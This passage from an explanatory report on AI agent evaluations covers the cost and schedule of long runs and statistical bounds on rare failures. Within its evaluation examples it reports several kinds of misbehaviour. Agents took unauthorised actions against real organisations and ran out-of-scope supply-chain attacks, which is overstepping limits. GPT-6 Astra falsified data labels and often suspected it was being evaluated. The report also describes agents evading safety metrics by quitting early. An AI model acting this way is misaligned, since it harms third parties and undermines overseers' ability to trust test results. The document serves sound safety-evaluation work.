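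The advert makes it possible to estimate the price of one successful baseline. On top of the base rate, METR offers contractors who succeed $50 for each hour the task takes people on average, and $100 for each of those hours if they are also the fastest. The table assumes that every attempt takes the task's average time and that half of the attempts succeed.

| | 8-hour task | 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|
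| Base pay for two attempts | $1,600 | $8,000 |
| Bonus for the success | $400 | $2,000 |
| Bonus for the fastest success | $800 | $4,000 |
| Total | $2,800 | $14,000 |

An attempt costs less than this if the person gives up early, but METR prefers several successful completion times per task, which costs more. In the worked example, a single 40-hour baseline would reduce the number of runs from 400 to 288, while ten eight-hour baselines would reduce it to 176.

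Long tasks therefore tend to lack measured human times. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, only five of which had measured human times. At $2,800 each, one successful baseline for each of the other 26 would cost at least $72,800. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even this larger suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best agents could already do most of it, and called for much longer tasks, for which baselines would cost even more.

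Some benchmarks use cheaper ways to compare agents with people. MLE-bench uses Kaggle's leaderboards, which cost OpenAI nothing. They show how well people did but not how long they worked, and contestants often have weeks or months. For PaperBench, OpenAI recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning and collected three attempts at each of four papers. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. This saves a lot of paid time, but it compares agents with the best of three people instead of a typical expert.

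A more ambitious comparison would use money instead of time. METR (2026) plots a curve for each agent and each person, showing the score they reach for a given expenditure. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains the resulting "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person are equally good value. To draw the curve, the evaluator needs the work graded at several points during an attempt. OpenAI graded one 36-hour run of o1 at five points, which comes to $330 at $66 per grading.

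### When failure rates need a human comparison

An evaluator can calculate an upper bound on an agent's failure rate from only the number of runs and the number of failures, without human baselines. Baselines matter when the evaluator describes the tasks the bound applies to. For example, a report that an agent had no failures on "40-hour tasks" requires someone to know that the tasks take humans 40 hours.

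Even a measured time depends on who does the work. Kwa and colleagues had both contractors and METR's own developers fix real problems in METR's code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took 5 minutes for a developer who knew the code and 81 minutes for a contractor. An evaluator who estimates times instead of measuring them can be wrong by a large factor without knowing it.

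Watching people work can also show whether a rule is reasonable. People break rules too. METR rejected some human attempts because the contractors had used forbidden AI tools. If several skilled people take the same shortcut as the agent, the instructions may be unclear or the shortcut may be normal practice in the field. The evaluator should then reconsider whether to count it as a failure.

It also helps to know that a person can complete the task without cheating. METR had people complete every task in its 2025 study at least once, often using its own staff and less strict conditions than for a timed baseline. If a task is impossible, an agent can only pass it by cheating, and its failure rate may be a poor guide to how the agent behaves on ordinary work. For an evaluator who only cares about misbehaviour, an untimed attempt like this is probably a better use of money than a full set of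 baselines.

A handful of human attempts can reveal only common shortcuts, though. PaperBench's agents visited forbidden websites in 1.5% of runs. If people did so as often, and independently, there would still be an 83% chance of seeing no violations in the 12 human attempts. It would take hundreds of human attempts, at thousands of dollars each for long tasks, to show that people misbehave less often than agents.

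### Where the other $45 goes

The worked example assumes the tasks already exist and the evaluator pays for no baselines. The $45 per run beyond tokens could be split equally among hardware, grading and human review. Ten hours on an A10 at $1.50 an hour cost $15, and five passes through the transcript by a grading model cost another $15. If the grader flags 7.5% of runs and one person spends two hours on each at $100 an hour, human review also averages $15 per run.

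The $50,000 would cover 625 runs if tokens were the only expense. The extra $45 per run reduces that to 400. Using six H100s instead of one A10 would raise the cost of a run to $260 and leave 192 runs. Keeping the A10 but having someone spend two hours on every transcript, flagged or not, would raise the cost to $310 and leave 161 runs.

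## How calendar time limits runs, and how many are carried out

In the worked example, the budget covers 400 runs and the schedule has room for 672, so money runs out first. Time is the tighter limit if

*c* / *h* < (*B* − *F*) / (*S* × *H*)

The left side is what a run costs per hour, and the right side is the money available for each hour on a slot. Here a run costs $125 / 10 = $12.50 per hour, while the evaluator has $50,000 / 6,720 = $7.44 for each hour on a slot. Longer runs don't change the result if their hourly cost stays the same.

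Some evaluations allow long runs at a low hourly cost. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős, a mathematics benchmark, lets an agent use up to $300 or 72 hours per problem. An agent that reached both limits would cost about $4 per hour. In 14 days, each of the 20 slots could finish four such runs, for a total of 80, although $50,000 would pay for 166.

### Why a one-day evaluation takes two weeks

METR estimates that the roughly 1,000 runs it needs for each agent, six per task, should take about a day. In practice, the whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

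Much of the work comes before the main runs. METR's staff first connect the new model and find out how it behaves. An unreleased model needs access controls, and staff may have to debug quirks in its interface. If the model's weights are public, they have to find a company that serves it reliably and, because the tasks are private, doesn't keep the data. Staff then try the model on a small development set, choose a scaffold and fix problems that would make the agent fail for reasons unrelated to its ability.

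The main runs often need restarting because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Once they finish, METR checks whether the token cap was high enough, and its reviewers look for cheating and settle any score changes before the final analysis. More machines do little to speed up most of these steps. If the runs take one day out of ten, doubling the number of machines saves half a day.

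METR's capacity also limits how many models it can test. After an update in May 2026, it still had not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

Building a new task can take far longer than running it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so on its first attempt.

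Breakdowns waste more time when runs are long. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the Zero Energy runs it completed, and that an infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. A crash near the end of a 42.6-hour run can waste almost two days.

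Suppose the infrastructure fails at random, once per 100 hours of running on average, and every failure restarts the run from the beginning. A ten-hour run then has a 90% chance of finishing without interruption, and each completed run takes an average of 10.5 hours of machine time, including failed attempts. A 42.6-hour run has only a 65% chance, and each completed run takes about 53 hours. Resuming from a saved state would avoid most of this loss, if the evaluator can restore both the machine and the agent's context.

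Some faults are discovered only after the runs have finished. Kapoor and colleagues found from their logs that one scaffold for an airline customer-service benchmark had leaked test data to its agents. They had already spent a significant amount on the runs and had to exclude the results. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router gave agents more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI plans to correct this in future versions, but it would need new runs to get results for the intended starting position, because they can't be recovered from the 23 runs that the two Astra models completed.

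Human review can also delay the results. In the worked example, the grader flags 7.5% of the 400 runs, or 30, and a person spends two hours reviewing each. That takes one person 60 hours, or seven and a half working days. The runs take a little over eight days, so the reviewer has to start before they finish to avoid a longer delay. Reviewing all 400 transcripts at the same rate would take one person 100 working days.

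### What parallel running can shorten

Kapoor and colleagues report that a single benchmark can take weeks if an evaluator runs its tasks one after another. They cut this to hours by spreading the tasks over hundreds of virtual machines, which are simulated computers rented from a cloud provider. At ten minutes each, 21,730 runs would take five months in sequence, or about 12 hours on 300 machines.

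To reach this speed, Kapoor and colleagues built a system from scratch, which they describe as a significant project. The software sets up each machine, gives it the right hardware for its task, limits how many tasks run at once and shuts everything down at the end. Setting up one benchmark could take a person a week before they standardised the process, and hours afterwards.

Finishing quickly also reduces the risk that the model changes during the evaluation. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind a given name without notice. An evaluation that lasts several weeks could therefore mix runs of two models without the evaluator knowing. A change to OpenAI's interface also broke several scaffolds during Kapoor and colleagues' project.

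A set of runs takes at least as long as its longest run, however many machines the evaluator has. Let *W* be the total hours of all the runs and *L* the hours of the longest one. With *S* slots, the set takes at least *W* / *S* hours and at least *L* hours. If the evaluator fills every free slot immediately, the set takes at most *W* / *S* + *L* hours, because all the slots are busy until the last run starts.

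The worked example's 400 runs take 200 hours on 20 slots and ten hours on 400 slots. Slots beyond 400 would save no more time. If one agent got stuck and its run lasted 40 hours, the evaluator with 400 slots would wait 40 hours for the complete set.

Long runs can differ widely in duration. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of its median. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours, so even if AISI had started all of that model's runs at once, it would have waited at least that long for the last one to finish.

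Stopping at the deadline and using only the finished runs removes the longest runs, which may be the most likely to contain a failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from especially difficult hacking problems, with an easier target placed outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs. The test has no comparison with easy problems, so it doesn't prove that struggling agents misbehave more often. If they do, discarding unfinished runs would make the failure rate look too low.

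Starting every run at once also leaves no chance to stop early based on the first results. The section on sequential tests covers this conflict.

Parallel runs also share the provider's rate limit, the number of tokens or requests it will process per minute for one customer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens in 15.4 hours, about 80,000 per minute. Twenty such runs would need about 1.6 million tokens per minute. With a limit of 800,000, only ten could go at full speed, and renting more machines would not help. Whether the limit includes cached input makes a large difference, since most of the input in a long run comes from the cache.

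If the evaluator caps clock time, an agent delayed by a rate limit gets less done than it otherwise would. Capping working time, which excludes such delays, avoids this problem but makes the evaluation take longer.

### Access before release

An evaluator who wants to report on a model before its release can't always choose the deadline. Outside evaluators' access before release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days, and some have had less than a week.

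According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, with high-throughput access for only two of them. Neither METR's one-to-two-week evaluation nor the worked example would fit into that window. In two days, each of the example's 20 slots could finish four ten-hour runs, for a total of 80 runs costing $10,000. The remaining $40,000 would go unspent for lack of time.

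Apollo nevertheless reported 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, plus 20,000 control runs with different instructions. Completing 30,000 ten-hour runs in three days would take more than 4,000 parallel slots, so Apollo's runs were almost certainly much shorter. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of the 10,000 runs (0.17%). If Apollo had done only 400 runs, it would have had about an even chance of never seeing this behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 36 of 100 runs, a rate high enough that 100 runs were plenty to detect it.

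Apollo doesn't treat Astra's low rate as strong evidence, because the testing period was short and Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that it was in an evaluation (in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one). More days of access would have helped with the first problem but not necessarily with the second.

The model can also change before release. AISI tested one version of Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer one, which performed better at hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change the institute's estimates. An evaluator who can't assume that two versions behave alike can't count runs of the first toward the total for the second.

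Developers have more control over the schedule than outside evaluators because they can keep testing until they decide to release. OpenAI made alignment tests a condition for using Astra internally and built some of its tests only after the model had finished training. An outside evaluator with three days would probably need to prepare its tasks beforehand.

### How many long runs evaluators report

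AISI makes ten attempts per model at two of its simulated networks, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. The length of these tasks is uncertain. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimated that The Last Ones would take a human expert 14 hours, but AISI now estimates roughly 20.

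In July 2026, AISI ran a single hacking challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. The failure rate across all the models was about 8%.

AISI later built a simulation of similar situations, in which the agent could not reach any real system, and used it to test GPT-6 Astra. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that AISI ran each starting scenario five times, for up to 200 turns. Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, directed the simulation.

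The best-known result, reported by Help Net Security in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), is that 29.2% of Astra's runs included a completed attack on software outside the scope of the task. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack. The article doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't tell how much evidence the zero for GPT-5.5 provides.

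OpenAI's system card reports that in AISI's simulation, Astra took out-of-scope actions in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. 60 of 499 is 12%, so the 29.2% must come from a different set of runs or a different way of counting. At five runs per scenario, 500 runs would cover only 100 scenarios.

The table lists these counts alongside the other evaluations described above.

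| Evaluation | Length | Cap per run | Runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time-horizon tasks | from minutes to more than 8 hours for a person | tokens and time | 6 per task, about 1,000 per agent | METR |
| The Last Ones | about 20 hours for a person | up to 100 million tokens | 10 per model | AISI |
| Cooling Tower | – | up to 100 million tokens | 10 for Mythos Preview | AISI |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | median 15.4 hours for the agent | – | 12 | Mathur |
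| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | median 42.6 hours for the agent | – | 11 completed, 1 cut short | Mathur |
| Hacking challenge, July 2026 | – | – | 122 across several models | AISI |
| AISI's simulation, internet not mentioned | – | 200 turns | 499 | OpenAI |
| AISI's simulation, internet ruled out | – | 200 turns | 500 | OpenAI |
| Apollo's simulated research task | – | – | 10,000, plus 20,000 controls | OpenAI |

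The runs known to last many hours come in sets of about a dozen per model. The counts in the hundreds and thousands come mostly from simulations with limited turns or from evaluations that include many short tasks. For example, 186 of METR's 1,000 runs are on tasks that it estimates would take a person eight hours or more (31 tasks, with six runs of each).

AISI's simulated networks mainly test whether an agent can carry out an attack, and small sets of runs suit that question. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts at Zero Energy, which leaves little doubt that it can usually break in. But 12 runs without misbehaviour would be much weaker evidence that an agent rarely misbehaves.

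The worked example, with 400 ten-hour runs of one agent, is more ambitious than any evaluation in the table known to use runs of that length. It also assumes that nothing goes wrong. If restarts take up half of the machine time, only 3,360 of the 6,720 slot-hours remain. That is enough for 336 runs, so time becomes the tighter limit.

This calculation assumes the lost hours cost nothing, which is reasonable if the machines were down and the agents used no tokens. If the evaluator instead pays for all the runs but has to discard half, the budget covers only 200 usable runs and money is again the tighter limit. Later calculations keep the count at 400, assuming no lost time or discarded runs.

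## Which failure rates a given number of runs can exclude

If the evaluator in the worked example completes all 400 runs without a failure, they can calculate which failure rates this result excludes.

### The bound for a clean record

Call the failure rate *p*. One run is clean with probability 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent, so that no run affects the result of another, all *n* of them are clean with probability

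(1 − *p*)^*n*

At a failure rate of 2%, 400 runs would all be clean only 0.03% of the time. At 1% the figure is 1.8%, and at 0.5% it is 13.5%. A clean record therefore makes a rate of 2% very hard to believe, while 0.5% remains plausible. To draw a line, the evaluator chooses an acceptable risk of error, α, usually 5%, and finds the failure rate at which a clean record would have exactly that probability:

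(1 − *p*)^*n* = α

*p* = 1 − α^(1/*n*)

With *n* = 400 and α = 0.05, *p* is 0.746%. This is the upper bound at 95% confidence.

At 95% confidence, the bound is about 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. To derive it, take logarithms of the equation to get *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln α. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about −ln α / *n*, and ln 0.05 is −2.996. For 90% confidence the 3 becomes 2.3, and for 99% it becomes 4.6. The approximation is slightly too cautious for small samples, giving 30% for ten runs when the exact bound is 25.9%.

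| Clean runs | Upper bound at 90% | Upper bound at 95% | Upper bound at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.6% | 25.9% | 36.9% |
| 30 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 14.2% |
| 60 | 3.8% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 400 | 0.57% | 0.75% | 1.14% |
| 1,000 | 0.23% | 0.30% | 0.46% |
| 3,000 | 0.077% | 0.100% | 0.153% |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more runs, while lowering the bound on the failure rate by a factor of ten takes ten times as many.

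The 95% means that the method gives a wrong answer at most 5% of the time, whatever the true failure rate. If 1,000 evaluators each ran an agent 400 times, and every agent had a true failure rate of 0.8%, about 40 evaluators would see no failures and wrongly report a rate below 0.75%. The other 960 would see at least one failure.

This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that a particular agent's failure rate is below 0.75%, because that probability also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before the test. The 0.75% figure is the highest failure rate that the evaluator can't yet exclude, and the actual rate may be far lower. But a rate of 0.75% could still mean many failures. If customers used the agent for 10,000 runs a month, 75 would fail.

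Two evaluators who see no failures in the same number of runs can also publish different bounds if one uses a one-sided interval and the other a two-sided interval. Kaur explains that a two-sided interval reserves half of the 5% error probability for errors in the other direction, which raises the upper bound for 400 runs without a failure to 0.92%.

Testing for several kinds of failure causes a similar problem. If an evaluator calculates a separate 95% bound for each of ten independent kinds, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can reach 40%. Using 99.5% confidence for each fixes this but raises each bound to 1.3%. A simpler solution is to count a run as failed if it contains any of the ten kinds. If no run fails, the 95% bound on the combined failure rate is 0.75%.

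The bound also applies only to the tasks the evaluator drew from. Kaur gives an extreme case in which the failure happens only on a kind of task that users request almost every time but the test almost never includes. A test with no failures would then provide no information about the failure rate in use, however many runs it contained.

### When some runs fail

The same reasoning works if the evaluator sees failures. With one failure in *n* runs, the upper bound is the rate at which one failure or none would have a probability of 5%:

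(1 − *p*)^*n* + *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = 0.05

This is the exact limit that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For *k* failures, the left side adds up the probabilities of every count from 0 to *k*. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit to decide whether to accept a control system whose workings the vendor keeps secret. The paper writes the limit as a quantile of the beta distribution, which a spreadsheet can calculate with BETA.INV(0.95, *k* + 1, *n* − *k*).

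| Failures seen | Approximate upper bound at 95% | Upper bound for 400 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 0.75% |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 1.18% |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 1.57% |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 1.93% |

Excluding a failure rate of 1% takes 299 runs if none fail but 473 if one does. 473 runs is more than the worked example allows, so a single failure there would make it impossible to exclude a 1% rate.

The usual textbook margin of error can't replace the Clopper-Pearson limit here, because it is zero when no run has failed. It is proportional to the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, with the observed failure rate used for *p*. GS and colleagues reject such approximations because they are unreliable near 0% and 100%. The Clopper-Pearson limit holds at any sample size, provided the runs are independent.

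GS and colleagues also count an episode as failed if the system doesn't achieve its goal, because otherwise a system could avoid every safety violation by stopping immediately. An AI agent could do the same by giving up in the first minute of every run, so evaluators who count only misbehaviour should also report the completion rate.

### Intervals for counts that evaluators have reported

The table gives two-sided 95% intervals for some of the counts in the previous section. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) also gives enough detail to separate the counts for the July 2026 incident by model. Of the 122 runs, 43 used Mythos 5 and 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol. One of the 10 affected runs used GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine used Mythos 5.

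| What was counted | Count | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 completes The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 30% | 6.7% to 65.2% |
| Mythos Preview completes The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 60% | 26.2% to 87.8% |
| Unsanctioned actions, all seven models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |
| Unsanctioned actions, Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| Unsanctioned actions, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 14.9% |
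| GPT-6 Astra falsifies data labels in Apollo's test | 17 of 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.10% to 0.27% |

AISI's ten attempts per model showed that both models could complete The Last Ones, but they give little evidence of which model is better at it. If both models had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons.

The interval for the 122 runs is much less reliable than its width suggests, because the runs weren't a random sample. They all used one hacking challenge. In some of them, AISI had misconfigured the prompt so that the agent wrongly believed it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters and given the agents open access to the internet. It examined these runs because a security alert had already revealed a problem, so the rate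 is probably higher than in AISI's other evaluations.

The runs weren't independent either, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter control of internet access and live monitoring of runs, so the 8.2% figure comes from a set-up that AISI no longer uses.

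The other five models had no affected runs in a combined 44. If all five were the same agent, this would exclude a rate above 6.6%. But each model had about nine runs, and nine unaffected runs exclude only rates above 28%.

Even a very large number of runs can give an unreliable failure rate. *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its hacking evaluation runs and found three in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Taken at face value, this is a rate of 1 in 47,000, with an interval from about 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000. But the rate combines several models, and the search was incomplete. Anthropic (2026) later found a fourth incident among transcripts that its original scan had missed. The interval covers only chance variation in which runs go wrong, so it doesn't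 account for unexamined runs.

### Excluding a rate and detecting a failure

Solving the equation for *n* gives the number of clean runs needed to exclude a chosen rate:

*n* = ln α / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

The table uses the worked example's prices, with each run costing $125 and lasting ten hours.

| Rate to exclude at 95% | Clean runs needed | Cost | Days on 20 slots | Slots needed to finish in 14 days |
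|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | $37,375 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $374,375 | 62.5 | 91 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $3,744,500 | 624 | 908 |

The evaluator can afford the top row and has about $12,600 left over. The middle row costs more than seven times the whole budget.

If the true failure rate is 0.1%, 2,995 runs have a 95% chance of containing at least one failure. With 400 runs the chance is only 33%, so an evaluator would see no failures about 67% of the time. An even chance of seeing at least one failure requires 693 runs, which would cost $86,625.

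Failing to detect a problem does not exclude it. If no failure occurs in 400 runs, the evaluator can report an upper bound of 0.75% on the failure rate. Saying that the agent "showed no misbehaviour" would also be true, but it could lead readers to assume a much lower rate.

To be likely to pass, an agent also needs a true failure rate well below the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and an agent's true rate is 0.05%. It has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. For an 80% chance, it would need a true rate of about 0.0075%, a thirteenth of the limit. If the evaluator decided in advance to allow one failure, the test would take 4,742 runs and cost an extra $218,000, and the chance of passing with a true rate of 0.05% would rise only to 31%.

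Finding a single failure doesn't establish a rate either. It proves only that a program can fail, as Ray and Thakkar (2026) point out in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*. They reduce the sampling needed for ordinary programs by reading the code. In one of their examples, a single logical check certifies 99.43% of a program's inputs as safe. Random tests then concentrate on the remaining 0.57%, where each test is 176 times as informative. Their tool needs deterministic programs whose branches a solver can analyse, so it can't reduce the number of runs needed to evaluate an agent built on a large neural network.

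### How far a clean record should move a belief

Kaur's paper, a preprint from July 2026 about tests made of short prompts, measures the strength of a clean record in another way. It compares two hypotheses about a model. Under one, the harm rate has a worrying value, *p*ᵤ. Under the other, it has an acceptable value, *p*ₛ, which Kaur usually sets at half the worrying one. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean record under the worrying hypothesis divided by its probability under the acceptable one:

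Λ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]^*n*

Multiplying the odds of the worrying hypothesis by the ratio Λ gives the odds after the test, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. For 520 clean prompts, Kaur gets a ratio of 0.77 when comparing a worrying failure rate of 0.1% with a rate of 0.05%. That result would lower a 50% belief in the worrying rate to 44%.

The formula needs only the number of independent trials, so it also applies to ten-hour runs. With 400 clean runs and candidate failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.13, which lowers a 50% belief in the higher rate to 12%. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.82, and the belief falls only to 45%. A clean record that costs $50,000 is therefore good evidence for distinguishing a 1% failure rate from 0.5%, but almost no use for distinguishing 0.1% from 0.05%.

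One observed failure can be stronger evidence than a clean record. When the acceptable rate is half the worrying one, the two are equally strong at a worrying rate of about

ln 2 / *n*

When a failure rate is compared with one half as high, a clean record and a single failure are equally strong evidence at a rate of 0.13% for 520 prompts and 0.17% for 400 runs. At lower rates, the failure is stronger evidence. For example, one failure in 400 runs would raise a 50% belief that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% to 62%, while a clean record would lower it to 45%.

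Kaur concludes that a clean record is the stronger evidence above that rate. At 1% with 520 prompts, it carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. A model with a harm rate of 1% should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so seeing only one also suggests that the rate is lower. Both results therefore favor the safer hypothesis, the clean record more strongly. The two results favor different hypotheses only at worrying rates below twice the crossing point, or about 0.35% for 400 runs.

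How small Λ needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who begins with even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator needs a Λ of 0.01, which takes 915 clean trials at a harm rate of 1% and 9,204 at 0.1%. If each trial were a ten-hour run, the trials would cost about $114,000 and $1.15 million, respectively.

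Kaur treats 100,000 trials as the most a benchmark could feasibly contain. That may be reasonable for prompts, but 100,000 runs like those in the example would cost $12.5 million. The paper's harm rates are also assumptions taken from published estimates for short exchanges, so they don't show how often long-running agents fail.

A better test can replace many trials. Kaur imagines a skilled attempt to provoke harm that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one such attempt fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to match this when the failure rate of concern is 0.1%. These success rates are hypothetical, and measuring them would require a model already known to be unsafe. A session in which a person tries a hundred approaches, each building on the last, also counts as only one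 trial.

### The precedent in software reliability

Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear plants faced the same problem decades ago, at far lower failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for a failure is more than a million years when testing one copy, and still 114 years when testing 10,000 copies in parallel. A single failure would also be far too few to estimate the rate precisely.

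Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, allowed one exception. If a system receives only one input a day in use, but a tester can feed it one every tenth of a second, the test takes about 16 months instead of a million years. Long agent runs don't benefit from this, because a ten-hour task takes the agent about ten hours in a test as well.

Evaluators of agents, though, are trying to exclude failure rates much higher than one in a billion. The worked example's 400 clean runs amount to 4,000 hours. If failures are equally likely at any time, this excludes rates higher than about one failure per 1,300 hours, which is just within the range Butler and Finelli called "moderate reliability". Their argument shows that testing alone becomes hopeless somewhere below the rates evaluators can currently exclude, not that testing agents is futile.

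Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if an observer begins with no opinion about a program and it then works for some time without failing, there is an even chance that it will work for the same time again. An evaluator with 400 clean runs and no other knowledge should likewise assign a probability of about 50% to the next 400 all being clean. The chance that 10,000 runs in use would all be clean is about 4%.

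Fixing the fault behind a failure doesn't make the test count as failure-free. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose developers fixed a fault after every failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that show up most often get fixed first, leaving the rare ones. A fix can also introduce new faults, so high confidence in the corrected program requires another long period without failures. Similarly, if a developer retrains an agent after a failure in run 350, the evaluator can't assume that the 349 clean runs describe the new model.

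According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating its most critical category of software, but notes that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified as "relatively modest".

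### What prior evidence can add

The Bayesian reply is that evaluators seldom start with no opinion. They may know how earlier models behaved or how the developer trained this one, and this knowledge could replace some of the runs. Littlewood and Strigini prefer the Bayesian approach because it gives a probability for the event that people care about, but they doubt that it helps much. In one of their examples, an observer who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after testing for a thousand hours essentially has to believe that figure before testing.

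The same thing happens with agents. Suppose an evaluator at first considers every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, and then learns something worth *k* clean runs. After *n* clean runs of the new agent, the probability that its failure rate is below *p* is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* + *k* + 1)

Prior evidence and new runs simply add up. The table shows what this means for a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

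| Prior evidence, in clean runs | Belief before testing | Belief after 400 clean runs | Clean runs needed for a 95% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 33% | 2,994 |
| 500 | 39% | 59% | 2,494 |
| 2,000 | 86% | 91% | 994 |
| 2,594 | 93% | 95% | 400 |

With the prior in the last row, the evaluator can afford enough runs to support the claim. But that prior requires the evaluator to be 93% sure of the claim before testing, and $50,000 of runs adds 2 or 3 percentage points. Anyone who doubts the prior has little reason to accept the conclusion.

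So the evaluator needs a good argument for the 2,594 runs. A developer's record with earlier models might provide one, but Littlewood and Strigini show that a short record proves little. If the last five products from some process all met a requirement, and nothing else is known, the probability that the sixth will meet it is (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 86%. This estimate assumes that the sixth product resembles the others, and they note that no convincing measure of similarity exists for software. None exists for language models either, and two versions of the same model can behave differently.

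Prior evidence can also increase the number of runs needed. GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in 1 of 35 runs of AISI's challenge. If an evaluator treats that result as evidence about a successor on similar tasks, reaching a 95% belief that the successor's rate is below 1% would take 437 runs without an unsanctioned action, compared with 298 for an evaluator who starts with no evidence. A developer who wants to do fewer runs because its earlier models had a good record should also have to accept more runs if their record was bad.

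Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still considered the basic message of their original paper valid two decades later, but they objected to people citing it for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The failure rate anyone can claim depends on the system and the available evidence, and faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible. With enough simulated testing, the main doubt becomes whether the test equipment and the method of judging results are trustworthy.

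They also argued that good engineering practice is mainly evidence that a program has no faults at all, and they called the probability of this the program's "probability of perfection". A prior that allows for perfection can make a clean record look like very strong evidence. Suppose an evaluator gives a 50% chance that an agent never fails in a certain way, and spreads the other 50% evenly over all failure rates up to 100%. After 400 clean runs, the probability of perfection rises to 99.8%.

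Nearly all of that gain comes from ruling out implausibly high failure rates. If the evaluator instead thinks that an imperfect agent would fail once in 500 runs, the same 400 clean runs raise the probability that the agent is perfect from 50% to only 69%. If an imperfect agent would fail once in 10,000 runs, they raise it to 51%. Perfection is also harder to defend for a language model than for a short program, because a model samples its words partly at random and gives some probability to almost any word.

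## Why repeated runs can count for less than their number

The 0.75% bound for 400 clean runs assumes that the runs are independent, and runs of the same task often aren't. GPT-5, for example, always succeeded on about a third of METR's tasks near the limit of its ability and always failed on another third. When an agent always gets the same result on a task, six runs provide no more information than one.

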